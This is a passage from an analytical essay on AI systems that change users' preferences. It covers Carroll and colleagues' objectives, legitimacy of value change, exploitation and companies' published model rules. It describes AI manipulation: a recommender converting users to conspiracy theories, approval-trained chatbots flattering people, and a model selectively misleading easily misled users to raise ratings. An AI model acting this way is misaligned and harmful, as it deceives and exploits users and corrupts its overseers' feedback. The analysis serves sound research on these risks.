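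One obvious approach is to score each step by the standards Bob has at that step. The first exposure then scores −100, because he still has his old standards, and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, converting him scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), while leaving him alone scores 10H. Converting him therefore scores lower over two steps (0 against 20) but higher over three or more (100 against 30 at three).

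Even if Bob had objected more strongly and scored the first exposure at −10,000, converting him would still give the higher total score from the 113th step on. A defender of adding up scores might reply that Bob's objection should grow with the time he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that both versions use the same scale, which is as hard to establish as it is for two different people.

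Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can have only two sets of standards, the results of the system's actions aren't random, and a change from the first set to the second is permanent. Suppose the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change, judged by the new standards, than it ever could without the change, judged by the old ones. Then over a long enough run, every optimal policy changes the person, because changing her lowers the total score by a fixed amount while the gain keeps accumulating. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers when the system stops, but the reasoning is much the same.

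Scoring each step by the standards of the moment can even favour a policy that every version of the person dislikes. In another of their examples, a woman at first scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions of her would rather be left alone. Yet over three steps, leaving her alone scores 15, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influencing her gets the higher total only because it makes her score everything more generously. Parfit found a similar fault in adding up satisfied desires, which he illustrated with the example of an addictive drug.

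### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose standards count. In another of their cases, adapted from Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him, but once he was a poet he would hate the life. In a further case, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now. Once she had energy, she would want the nudges, even on days when she was tired.

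The table below shows which policy each objective favours over several steps, if Bob starts with his original outlook, Derek with his ambition and Diana tired.

| Objective | Standards that score each step | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step | Nudge her |
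| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Constrained | Those of the moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| Myopic | Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
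| Privileged | One set that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unanimous improvement | Every set the person could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

The final objective gives a system the most freedom to manipulate people, because their earlier standards don't count. It makes converting Bob the best policy even with only one step, since the converted Bob scores his conversion at 100, while the original Bob would score being left alone at only 10.

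The initial objective can trap people in their existing preferences, even though it seems to remove the incentive to change anyone. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers learned his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Asking him again later may not help, because he will give the same answer while the system keeps him converted. A system can also push someone away from the standards it is serving. It satisfies Derek's ambition by making him a poet, but as a poet he scores his life at −10 a step.

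Under the natural shifts objective, the system follows the standards a person would have developed without it. This allows his standards to change, but the system can't help him improve on the course he would have taken without it, and it still makes Derek a poet. The constrained objective protects Derek, but only by forbidding all influence. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues give, the only policy left is to do nothing. Forbidding influence is a poor rule for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change.

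A myopic system optimizes only for the next step, so it gains nothing from changing someone now in order to please them later. It can still do harm in a single step. A myopic recommender may show clickbait, for example, because it doesn't take into account the user's disillusionment after clicking. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid this, but a longer horizon could also let a system discover ways of making people dependent on it.

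It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's system chose each video by predicting how long the user's session would last. It made one choice at a time, but its predictions included what the user would do later. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough and engineers keep retraining such a system on the results, it converges on the policy that long-range planning would have chosen.

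Building a system to satisfy one privileged set of a person's preferences works if the designer chooses that set well. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put a person in that state to ask what she prefers.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves. It lets a system influence a person only if every possible version of her would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. The system can persuade Taylor to be either, because Taylor the cook, Taylor the teacher and undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. But the possible versions of Bob disagree, as do those of Diana, so the rule doesn't let the system influence them.

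Bob and Diana get the same treatment throughout the table because their scores and the effects of each action are the same. No objective that uses only these numbers can protect Bob from conspiracy theories while getting Diana to exercise. Most people would want to treat them differently, presumably because they think conspiracy theories are bad for people and exercise is good for them, though Diana may be right that she needs a rest. An engineer can add such judgements to the model, but they have to come from outside it.

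These are toy examples, in which everyone knows what each version of a person wants. They show that each objective can fail, but not that it often does. What counts as inaction is also less clear for a real feed than for Bob's. A feed has to show something, and even Twitter's chronological list depended on whom people followed, which the ranking had influenced.

### What training on approval rewards

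Engineers mostly didn't choose among these objectives on purpose, but Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods come close to some of them. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time approximates the real-time objective. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. This is similar to the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. Anything that makes them rate the answer higher earns reward, including flattery, a confident tone and leaving out awkward facts.

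A system built to win approval can have an incentive to manipulate only a few people. In an invented example, 5% of users are easy to mislead. A flattering, misleading answer wins approval from 95% of them but only 20% of everyone else, while an honest answer wins approval from 70% of each group.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Answer everyone honestly | 70% |
| Mislead everyone | 24% |
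| Mislead only the easily misled | 71% |

If the model can tell the two groups apart, training will favour the last policy. The company would see approval rise by about one point, which would look like a small improvement in the product.

Personalisation makes it easier to tell people apart. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalising models but warns that a system could gradually move users towards preferences that suit the system's objectives while seeming to serve the users' objectives, and calls this "preference laundering". The paper gives no measurements to support this warning.

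There is some evidence that the pressure exists. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that learning from such feedback had contributed to sycophancy. Carroll and colleagues cite sycophantic chatbots and clickbait as the kind of behaviour their analysis would predict. But a model can flatter everyone without singling out the people most open to it, and people can enjoy flattery without coming to want different things. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence of changed wants, since people who talked with warm chatbots for a month became keener on AI companionship. However, the researchers set how warm the model was, whereas in the invented example the training process must discover both the tactic and whom to use it on.

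### How the objectives fit the four views

Carroll and colleagues don't match their objectives to the face-value, endorsement and historical views or to the view about poor conditions. The pairings that follow are only one way to match them.

The real-time objective is closest to the face-value view because it counts each preference for as long as the person has it and ignores where it came from. The myopic objective treats present preferences the same way but disregards future ones.

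The final objective resembles the endorsement view because it relies on what the person approves of once everything has happened. It would allow Alice's guilt-free fast food and Ben's evenings. Unanimous improvement is stricter because it requires approval from every version of the person. But a reward function doesn't capture what Frankfurt meant by endorsement. It gives each action one score, while Ana both wants to scroll and wishes that she didn't. Estimating her scores from her clicks will mostly measure the craving, while asking her in the morning will mostly measure the wish. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that learning from behaviour can lead a system to treat giving in to temptation as a preference.

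The initial objective is somewhat like Christman's 1991 test, under which a desire isn't a person's own if she would have resisted its development. The natural shifts and constrained objectives also depend on a person's history, since they compare her with how she would have developed without the system. But Christman would allow influence that the person could accept, while the constrained objective forbids all influence. It would forbid Chloe's exercise app, even though she asked the app to change her. If it applied to teachers, it would also prevent Hayek's pupils from learning to love poetry at school. Under the initial objective, an adviser would keep encouraging the student who became a happy vet to go into banking.

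A designer could use the privileged objective to rule out preferences formed in poor conditions by choosing the standards a person would have in good conditions. The objectives that treat inaction as a neutral starting point instead accept such preferences if they would have developed without the system. Dev had no friends nearby before he started using the chatbot, and without it he might have given up on people. In that case, the natural shifts objective would have the system satisfy the preferences he would have had after giving up.

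None of the eight objectives depends on how a preference changes. Suppose one system changes Ben's idea of a good evening by giving him arguments he can answer, and another does it through a ranking he can't see. If his scores before and after are the same in both cases, and the two methods score the same, the objectives rate the two systems equally. The framework does allow an objective to depend on everything that happened along the way, so an engineer could penalise hidden influence. But somebody would first have to specify which influence counts as hidden.

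Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that a person in their model can't directly rate the change from one cognitive state to another, and they suggest allowing this in future work. This would let the model represent Ana's wish to be rid of her craving. The rating would still come from the person at one point in time, so it wouldn't settle whether to ask Ben before or after he changed.

### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

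The objectives that try to prevent influence fail partly because some influence is welcome. *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts by Nora Ammann, argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. The first of its three premises, set out in *Premise one* (Ammann 2023), is that people's values can really change. The requirement not to prevent legitimate changes rules out protecting people as the initial objective does, by holding them to whatever they first wanted.

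Ammann uses "legitimacy" to describe how a change comes about, rather than whether the new values are good. She compares a man who suspects that jazz is worth appreciating, spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it, with a woman who comes to love jazz through a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs. In her view, the main difference is how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

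Ammann also considers someone who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps showing them videos about it. She finds this neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, because the person didn't set out to like jazz and the platform may have weakened their ability to change course, though much less than a cult would. Ben's case is very similar. He could have closed the app on any evening, but he couldn't foresee how a year of using it would change him.

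This criterion captures the distinction that the eight objectives miss, and designers can apply it without deciding whether jazz or clips are worth loving. It works less well for people who deliberately give up the power to change course. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests. If a process is legitimate only when the person can redirect it, her plan looks suspect because the assistant would refuse to let her change it. Yet Odysseus made the same kind of arrangement with his sailors, and it is a standard example of self-government. A better criterion would probably be whether the person understood what she was giving up and for how long.

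Kanwal and Tran propose that AI developers should govern how a person's preferences develop instead of satisfying them at a single moment. They want that development to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation and empowering. Their proposal combines parts of the endorsement and historical views, but a preference can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Ben's new taste is coherent and he endorses it, but it doesn't rest on anything he has learned about evenings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations, whose values also shift between generations and when circumstances change.

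### Telling a change of mind from a slip

An engineer has to know that a preference changed before asking whether the change was legitimate. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady people's moral judgements are when nobody is trying to influence them. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

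On average, people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. The researchers conclude that this isn't just random noise, because it was related to how hard people found a choice and how many factors they considered. That seems too quick, because people also make more mistakes on hard questions, and someone who never changed her mind but answered one question in ten by mistake would show about 10% instability. The statistical models that the researchers fitted to each person's answers in each session are better evidence of real change. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the relationship was weak.

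Instability also made people harder to predict. For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For GPT-2, an older language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points.

Many participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. Those reasons may be unreliable, though, because people in the Lund experiments gave fluent reasons for answers they had never given. Asking can also change a preference. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment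 more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers mean the same thing.

The study involved laypeople making imaginary decisions, and about 1,000 of the 1,410 people who started dropped out too early or failed attention checks. Two weeks is also short compared with the year in which Ben's tastes changed. But if it is this hard to interpret changes that nobody caused, it will be harder still for a feed that tracks only what Ben watches and affects what he sees.

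### Aligning with a role

If preferences change, conflict and are hard to measure, designers could stop treating them as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the common assumption that an AI system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as fully as possible. They point out that it's unclear what this means once her preferences change or differ between contexts. They propose aligning a system with norms that suit its social role. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a relevant stake. The rules that AI developers publish for their assistants can be read as an attempt to write down such standards, though developers have mostly not negotiated them in this way.

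This approach handles Bob's case better than any of the eight objectives. A good assistant doesn't turn its users into conspiracy theorists, even if the converted Bob were delighted. The approach can also treat Diana's case differently, because people expect a personal trainer to urge them on when they are tired. The cases differ because the systems have different purposes, which no scores for Bob or Diana would capture.

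Preferences would still matter a great deal. An assistant booking a restaurant for Alice has to know what she likes to eat. Her preferences would determine the details of what a good assistant does for her, but no longer how it may influence her.

The proposal is weakest where people disagree about the role. A company could say that its feed is meant to entertain, and that it does this well by keeping Ben entertained for two hours. A critic might answer that a good entertainer doesn't train the audience to stay longer. The norms for assistants are somewhat clearer because human assistants, doctors and librarians have long worked under similar ones, whereas a feed that adjusts to each viewer has no close equivalent. If companies define the role themselves, they can choose standards they already meet.

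But a role can sometimes resolve a conflict between earlier and later preferences without anybody deciding which are the person's own. Some casinos let gamblers put themselves on a list of people to turn away for an agreed period. The doorman can turn a gambler away without knowing whether his wish to come in is more his own than his earlier wish to be kept out. An assistant could offer Alice the same arrangement for a period she chose, and ask her again on a set date.

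## What an AI assistant should do when asked to serve a cultivated preference

Alice told her assistant in advance to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, so it can follow that instruction. Most people leave no such instruction. Ana, for example, might ask a chatbot at midnight to find her twenty more clips like the last one. If the chatbot finds them, it could be respecting her choice or helping someone take advantage of her.

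### Exploitation by consent

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of a person. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in his 1996 book *Exploitation* that a person can agree to a deal, gain from it and still be exploited. An English court heard a clear example in 1903. The master of a ship in danger in a gale had asked a tug for help, and the tug's master had refused to provide a rope for less than £1,000. The ship's master sensibly accepted, because he might otherwise have lost his ship. The court refused to enforce the bargain and awarded the tug £200.

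Wertheimer measured unfairness by comparing a deal with the one the parties would have reached in a competitive market, where neither could profit from the other's special difficulty. Suppose a companion app charges new customers £10 a month because it competes with other apps for them. After a year, Dev would pay up to £60 a month to keep his chatbot, which remembers what he has told it, and the company raises his price to £50. He pays willingly, and by his own reckoning he is still £10 a month better off than without it. But a newcomer gets the same service for £10, so the company collects the other £40 only because Dev is attached.

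The comparison is less useful for a free feed. One could count Ana's lost sleep as the price, but if every feed keeps people up equally late, that is also the competitive price. In 2003 the philosopher Ruth Sample offered a broader account, in which exploiters fail to respect the people they benefit from, for example by neglecting what those people need to live well. On this account, a company exploits Ana if it earns money from hours she regrets and does nothing about it, whatever its competitors do. It is harder to apply than Wertheimer's account, because people first have to agree on what living well requires.

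Wertheimer also discussed the nonworseness claim. If the company would have done nothing wrong by refusing to deal with Dev, and he is better off paying £50 than losing the chatbot, it seems odd that dealing with him is worse than refusing. This argument has some force if Dev already had the want, but much less if the company created it, because then we should also consider how he would be without that want. Similarly, a tug's master who had cut a ship's anchor cable could hardly defend his price by saying that the ship was better off with his help.

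An assistant also rarely has to choose between serving someone on bad terms and turning him away, because it can serve him on fair terms. Turning him away may do him no good. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that people who can't get warm conversation on a regulated platform go to less supervised chatbots rather than making friends.

### Creating a want, profiting from it and serving it

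An assistant's obligations to someone with a cultivated preference depend a good deal on who cultivated it. It may have been the assistant itself, its *operator* (the business that offers the assistant to the public), or another company. Or the person may have asked for the preference to be cultivated, as Chloe did.

A company that cultivated a want has the heaviest duties. It should tell the person what it was trying to increase, stop strengthening the want, and make it easy to leave. It can't use the person's approval as a defense if its product helped produce that approval. It may also have to help with the consequences. Just as a doctor whose prescriptions left a patient dependent on painkillers shouldn't simply stop prescribing them, a company shouldn't withdraw a companion overnight from people it encouraged to rely on one. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o,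 a model to which some users had become attached, from ChatGPT on 13 February (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Two weeks is short notice for someone who talked to it every evening, even if OpenAI never meant to create the attachment.

A company can also profit from a want that somebody else created. Suppose a general-purpose assistant earns a commission for every hour of video that its users watch. It didn't give Ana her taste for clips, but it earns more when she fails to stop. It should at least disclose the commission, and it shouldn't suggest more clips than she asked for. Similarly, a barman may serve regulars whose taste for whisky he didn't create, but he shouldn't pour doubles when they order singles.

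An assistant that just serves a want has only the ordinary duties to do the job well and be honest. A librarian who hands over a thriller doesn't need to know how the reader came to like thrillers. But few commercial assistants have as little to gain as the librarian. Even a developer that charges a flat monthly fee earns more if people renew, so it gains from habits that bring them back.

If a person asked for a preference to be cultivated in her, her request sets the limits. Chloe's running app may use techniques she doesn't notice, provided that she agreed to this and could accept them if she learned what they were, like the smoker who went to a hypnotist. It should explain how it works if she asks, and stop when she tells it to or after whatever delay she chose. She agreed only to be made to want to run, so if the app also makes her want its own brand of shoes, the company is in the same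 position as any other firm that plants a want.

An assistant can help cause a preference that it is later asked to serve. When Dev first asks a general-purpose assistant for company, the assistant has done nothing to create that want. A year later he wants this assistant in particular, partly because of how it has talked to him. The same is true of almost anyone who has come to rely on an assistant. A developer therefore has more responsibility for people's wish to keep talking to its model than for their taste in food or films.

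### Four rules for an assistant

An assistant that followed the face-value view would do what the person asked unless another of her wants outweighed it. It would need little information, because she has usually just told it what she wants. But it would treat a want that its own operator had cultivated in her like any other, so its mistakes would tend towards exploitation.

To follow the endorsement view, an assistant has to know whether the person approves of what she wants. Conversation helps with this. A feed can only record that a man looked at a video for twelve seconds, but an assistant can ask him about it, and people often volunteer remarks like "I know I should be asleep". If it has a memory, it may also know what Ana said at breakfast about her evenings. But someone who says she really shouldn't have another slice of cake usually still wants it, and an assistant that takes every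 such remark as a second-order volition will nag people. Asking can also influence the answer, especially with a leading question like "Is this really how you want to spend your evening?" And if the assistant or its operator has shaped what the person approves of, her approval is a weaker reason to serve the preference.

The historical view requires information that the person often doesn't have. Ben can say that he got into clips last winter, but he doesn't know what the ranking system was optimizing for, and neither does a chatbot with no connection to the feed. An assistant run by the feed's company could know a lot if the company gave it the records. So the view is hardest to apply for an assistant that only serves a preference. It is easiest for an assistant whose operator cultivated the preference, and that assistant also has the strongest duty to apply it. An assistant that treated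 every unknown history as suspect would question most of people's tastes, while one that assumed the best would in effect adopt the face-value view.

To follow the view about poor conditions, an assistant would have to know what else a person could do and what she has learned to expect for herself. Conversations are a misleading source for this. Dev might never mention his colleagues to a companion he talks to at night, and an assistant could easily conclude that he has nobody. The assistant's idea of a good life also comes partly from the company that trained it, and people tend to assume that other people's true selves share their own values. An assistant that withheld things on this basis would often be paternalistic. If it only told people about options they hadn't mentioned, its mistakes would do little harm.

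The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that aren't voluntary enough to count as the person's own, from hard paternalism, which overrides choices that are. John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge explains the appeal of the soft kind. If there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, Mill thought that others could normally warn him but not stop him. The four views disagree about which choices are a person's own, so they also disagree about when interference is soft. Refusing Ana is soft paternalism on the endorsement view. Refusing Ben would be hard paternalism on that view, but a defender of the historical view might say that Ben, like the man at the bridge, hasn't been warned yet.

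An assistant that isn't sure whether someone wants to be stopped has better options than refusing. Suppose 40% of the people who ask for clips at midnight would like something to stop them, which is about the share of participants in the time-limit experiment who wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth. Suppose also that a one-line reminder benefits each of them by 5 and annoys everyone else by 1, while a refusal benefits each of them by 8 and annoys everyone else by 10. The average net benefit is then 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 for the reminder and 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 10 = −2.8 for the refusal. Under these assumptions, reminding people is worthwhile if more than about 17% of them want to be stopped, but refusing is worthwhile only if more than about 56% do.

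Apart from the 40%, these figures are invented. The calculation also rests on the assumption that what matters is whether the person would like to stop, which is close to the endorsement view. But it shows why a small intervention can be right when a large one would be insulting, and why even a small one should not be repeated once the person has answered it. If Ben has said that he is happy with his evenings, the chance that he wants to stop might be 5%. Reminding him again would then be worth 0.05 × 5 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.7.

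### Four requests

The verdicts of the four views differ most over Ben and Dev.

| | Face-value view | Endorsement view | Historical view | View about poor conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's wish to scroll | Counts, but so does her wish to stop | Not her own | Not her own | Hardly applies |
| Ben's taste for clips | Counts | His own | Open until he learns how it arose | Counts, unless the feed has dulled or hidden the alternatives |
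| Chloe's taste for running | Counts | Her own | Her own, if she could accept the methods | Counts, unless an oppressive norm lay behind her request |
| Dev's preference for a chatbot | Counts | His own, if he is glad to have it | His own, unless he would reject the app's tactics | Open until he has had a real chance of company |

Suppose each of them now asks a general-purpose assistant for help, and that its developer had no part in cultivating the want.

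Suppose Ana asks for her twenty clips at midnight. If she has never mentioned wanting to stop, the assistant should find them. She is already better off than she would be with the feed, because the list ends. If she has said she hates staying up, the assistant should remind her once, without lecturing her about sleep, and perhaps offer three clips instead. If she has asked it to hold her to an eleven o'clock limit, it should do so and let her change the arrangement in the morning. In each case the assistant needs to know only what Ana has said about herself, not what scrolling does to people in general.

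If Ben wants two hours of clips picked out for him every evening, the assistant should pick them. If he wonders aloud why he has come to like them so much, it should explain how ranking systems work and admit that it doesn't know how his affected him. It could offer, once, to help him get his viewing record from the platform and look at how his evenings have changed. If he isn't interested, it should drop the subject. It could also choose some of the clips based on his other interests, since he may have stopped thinking of them.

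If the company that runs Ben's feed also runs the assistant, the assistant owes him more. It should tell him, without being asked, what the feed was designed to increase, show him his viewing month by month, and choose clips by what he asks for rather than by what has kept him watching longest. This will probably reduce viewing time somewhat, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the people responsible for viewing time.

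Suppose Chloe asks the assistant to be harder on her when she skips a run. It can agree, and it should ask what she means by harder. Most people could accept being reminded of their own plans. Remarks about her weight might work better, but she might resent them later. If she mentions a sore knee, the assistant should tell her to rest it, even though she asked it not to accept excuses, because she presumably didn't mean injuries.

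Dev asks the assistant to promise that it will always be there, and to write a message declining his sister's Sunday invitation by saying he is ill, so that he can stay in and talk to it. It shouldn't make the promise, because its developer may retire it. It can help him decline, though it might suggest that he say he wants a quiet evening instead of inventing an illness. If he has spoken fondly of his sister before, it can ask whether another day would suit him better. It should stay good company whatever he decides, because turning cold whenever he chose it over people would be using his attachment to manage him. It should also say goodnight when he does, without trying to keep him talking.

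### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed themselves to

The endorsement view appears almost word for word in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company released in January 2026 and uses to train its AI model, Claude. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage excessive engagement or reliance, and it accepts only reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

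Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, as a defender of the face-value view would want. Claude should give weight to their long-term flourishing too, and it may discourage dependence that it can reasonably infer is against someone's interest, which is closer to the view about poor conditions. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom we return to because the friendship is good for us and not out of compulsion. To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude can draw on what people have generally learned about being good for one another. Anthropic says people mostly regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful.

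The phrase about reflection doesn't specify what the person knows while she reflects, so it is open to the objection about shaped endorsement. If Dev reflects with a full account of how the chatbot kept him talking, Anthropic is applying something like Christman's 2009 test. If he consults only his present feelings, Anthropic is applying Frankfurt's test, and a year of conversation with Claude could produce the approval that makes his reliance acceptable. Anthropic also wants people to leave their conversations feeling better off, but in the month-long trial of warm chatbots, people liked the chatbot and wanted more of it without becoming any healthier.

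Appealing to general human experience helps because one user's approval can't change that experience. But it includes that of Ana's mother, who thought all entertainment idle. The comparison with a friend also leaves out motive. A friend doesn't usually earn money from our visits, whereas Anthropic writes that Claude is central to its commercial success.

Operators are another source of pressure. Anthropic tells Claude to follow an operator's unusual instructions if a legitimate business might plausibly have a reason for them, and to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm rises. Almost every legitimate business wants its customers to come back, so an instruction to discourage people from saying goodbye would have a plausible business reason. Claude's reason for rejecting it would have to be the harm, which is hard to see in any one conversation.

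OpenAI starts closer to the face-value view. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025), the public rules for how its models should behave, describes the assistant as a tool and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe. To avoid paternalism, OpenAI lets users override as many of these rules as it can. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be ruling on morality for everyone.

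One of the few rules that no one can override applies directly to Dev. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant, even for someone who sees it as a companion. The rule doesn't depend on the user's approval, so shaping his approval can't weaken it. It is somewhat paternalistic, because it would also limit a man who has good friends and still prefers the chatbot.

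OpenAI's rule about its own motives is more vulnerable. The company says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The rule depends on how OpenAI decides which time is beneficial. If it asks users afterwards, it will count Ben's two hours as beneficial, along with the evenings of anyone whose standards had changed with their habits. The final objective has this weakness because it judges everything by the preferences a person ends up with.

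Another weakness is that users can change some rules without meaning to. OpenAI lets the context of a conversation, or the user's history, override what it calls guidelines, which include tone and style. Truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks, because OpenAI doesn't want them to drift unnoticed. That distinction is sensible for facts, but warmth is part of tone, and in the trial warmth made people want more AI companionship. A model could therefore grow warmer with Dev month by month, responding to cues he never intended as requests, without breaking any rule about style.

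OpenAI has since revised the document. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's notice of 29 October, which sets out a new framework of five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision adds guidance on memory and personalisation and drops most of the detailed guidance on style. In Dev's case, faithfulness to intent and human agency could easily conflict, because he asks for a companion and may lose some of his ability to live without one. Memory could help with such conflicts if it let a model remind people of their earlier wishes, but it also makes the model harder to replace.

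Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. In March 2026 OpenAI changed one model to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the hints that companion apps drop when users try to leave. On 29 October, according to Releasebot, it reduced flattering language in GPT-6 on its free and cheapest plans, but left the main GPT-6 model unchanged for Plus and Pro subscribers. It isn't clear how the models came to use such phrasing, but training on users' approval could produce it without anybody intending it. A published rule against fostering reliance therefore needs to be backed by tests of how the model behaves over months of conversation.

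### Limits on how much a system may change someone

Two proposals from 2026 would govern how preferences form, not just how well a system satisfies them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran describe a system that tries to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. They write four of their five conditions as mathematical constraints and describe the fifth only in words, as a duty to keep her options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

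The endorsement constraint requires that the person, judging by her final preferences, not be dissatisfied with what happened. Taken alone, it has the same fault as the final objective, since Bob, who was converted into a conspiracy theorist, would satisfy it. Kanwal and Tran rely on the other constraints to exclude such cases. One forbids a system from making a person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect her preferences. This would rule out Bob's conversion and stop a chatbot from letting Dev believe that it missed him. It doesn't cover values, so it helps little with Ben, who may have no false beliefs about his evenings.

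Another constraint limits how much the system influences a person's preferences. The designer measures the distance Δ(t) between the preferences the person is expected to have at time t under the system and under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. The system has to keep Δ(t) below a cap at every step and keep its sum over all steps within a budget.

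Suppose, as before, that the number of minutes of clips Ben considers reasonable in an evening starts at 30 in January and rises by ten a month. Without the feed, it would have stayed at 30. Then Δ is 10 in February, 20 in March and 60 in July. A cap of 60 would stop the drift in July even though each monthly change is small, which is an advantage over asking him whether he objects to each increase.

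The details need work, however. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but a feed that raised Ben's standard by the full 60 minutes in February and then held it there would never exceed the cap. To limit speed, they would have to cap the change in Δ from one month to the next. The budget also counts a change again for every month it lasts, so a permanent love of poetry would use up more of it than a passing craze of the same strength, even though the lasting preference is more plausibly the person's own. Using a human teacher as the baseline would solve this for poetry, but a company that makes a companion app could choose the average companion app as its baseline and find that its own app had hardly influenced anyone.

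Xu and colleagues pay more attention to the conversation itself. They think that restricting warm conversation for everybody removes real benefits, and that special rules for listed vulnerable groups miss people outside those groups. They would have a system respond to *vulnerability situations*, which are combinations of a person's state, the subject, how the relationship is developing and the product's design. In one of these, the autonomy situation, a system steers a person's decisions through framing and warmth, or gradually takes over the decisions. Because the person may be entirely satisfied with this, Xu and colleagues conclude that surface consent isn't evidence of autonomy.

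The claim that a system should never treat agreement as authorisation addresses the objection about shaped endorsement directly, but it goes too far. Chloe's agreement is what authorises her app. It would be better for a system to discount agreement in proportion to how much the system has influenced it. The paper's own principle of respect supports this, since it requires a system to treat what people say about their situation as evidence and not as a symptom.

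Xu and colleagues also propose safeguards against paternalism. The system should infer only what it needs for its reply, let people dispute its assessment, prefer mild and reversible steps, and never keep a lasting classification of a user. The last safeguard is hard to reconcile with their claim that growing attachment is visible only across many conversations. An assistant that forgets its assessment of Dev every night can't notice that he has stopped mentioning his sister. It could keep his own words, such as his remark in spring that he missed playing chess, without labeling him dependent. Xu and colleagues admit that current systems can't reliably do most of what they ask for.

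Critics can object that such proposals give developers power over what people come to want. Somebody has to choose the baseline, the budget and the date on which the person looks back. Kanwal and Tran call these choices normative and want them stated openly. They add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, and that a system may then have to intervene. On that basis, a company could decide that Ben is addicted and try to change him. Hayek worried about an economist who thought he knew better than consumers what they should spend their money on, and a company that talks to millions of people every day could act on such a belief far more effectively.

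Kanwal and Tran can reply that these companies already have the power. A feed influences people's tastes even if nobody measures the effect and its developer refuses to think about it. This seems right, but it is a much better argument for limiting the influence than for giving it a goal. A rule that caps how far a feed may move people's standards reduces the company's power over them, while a rule that it should move them towards reading, exercise or friendship increases that power, even if most users would be better off.

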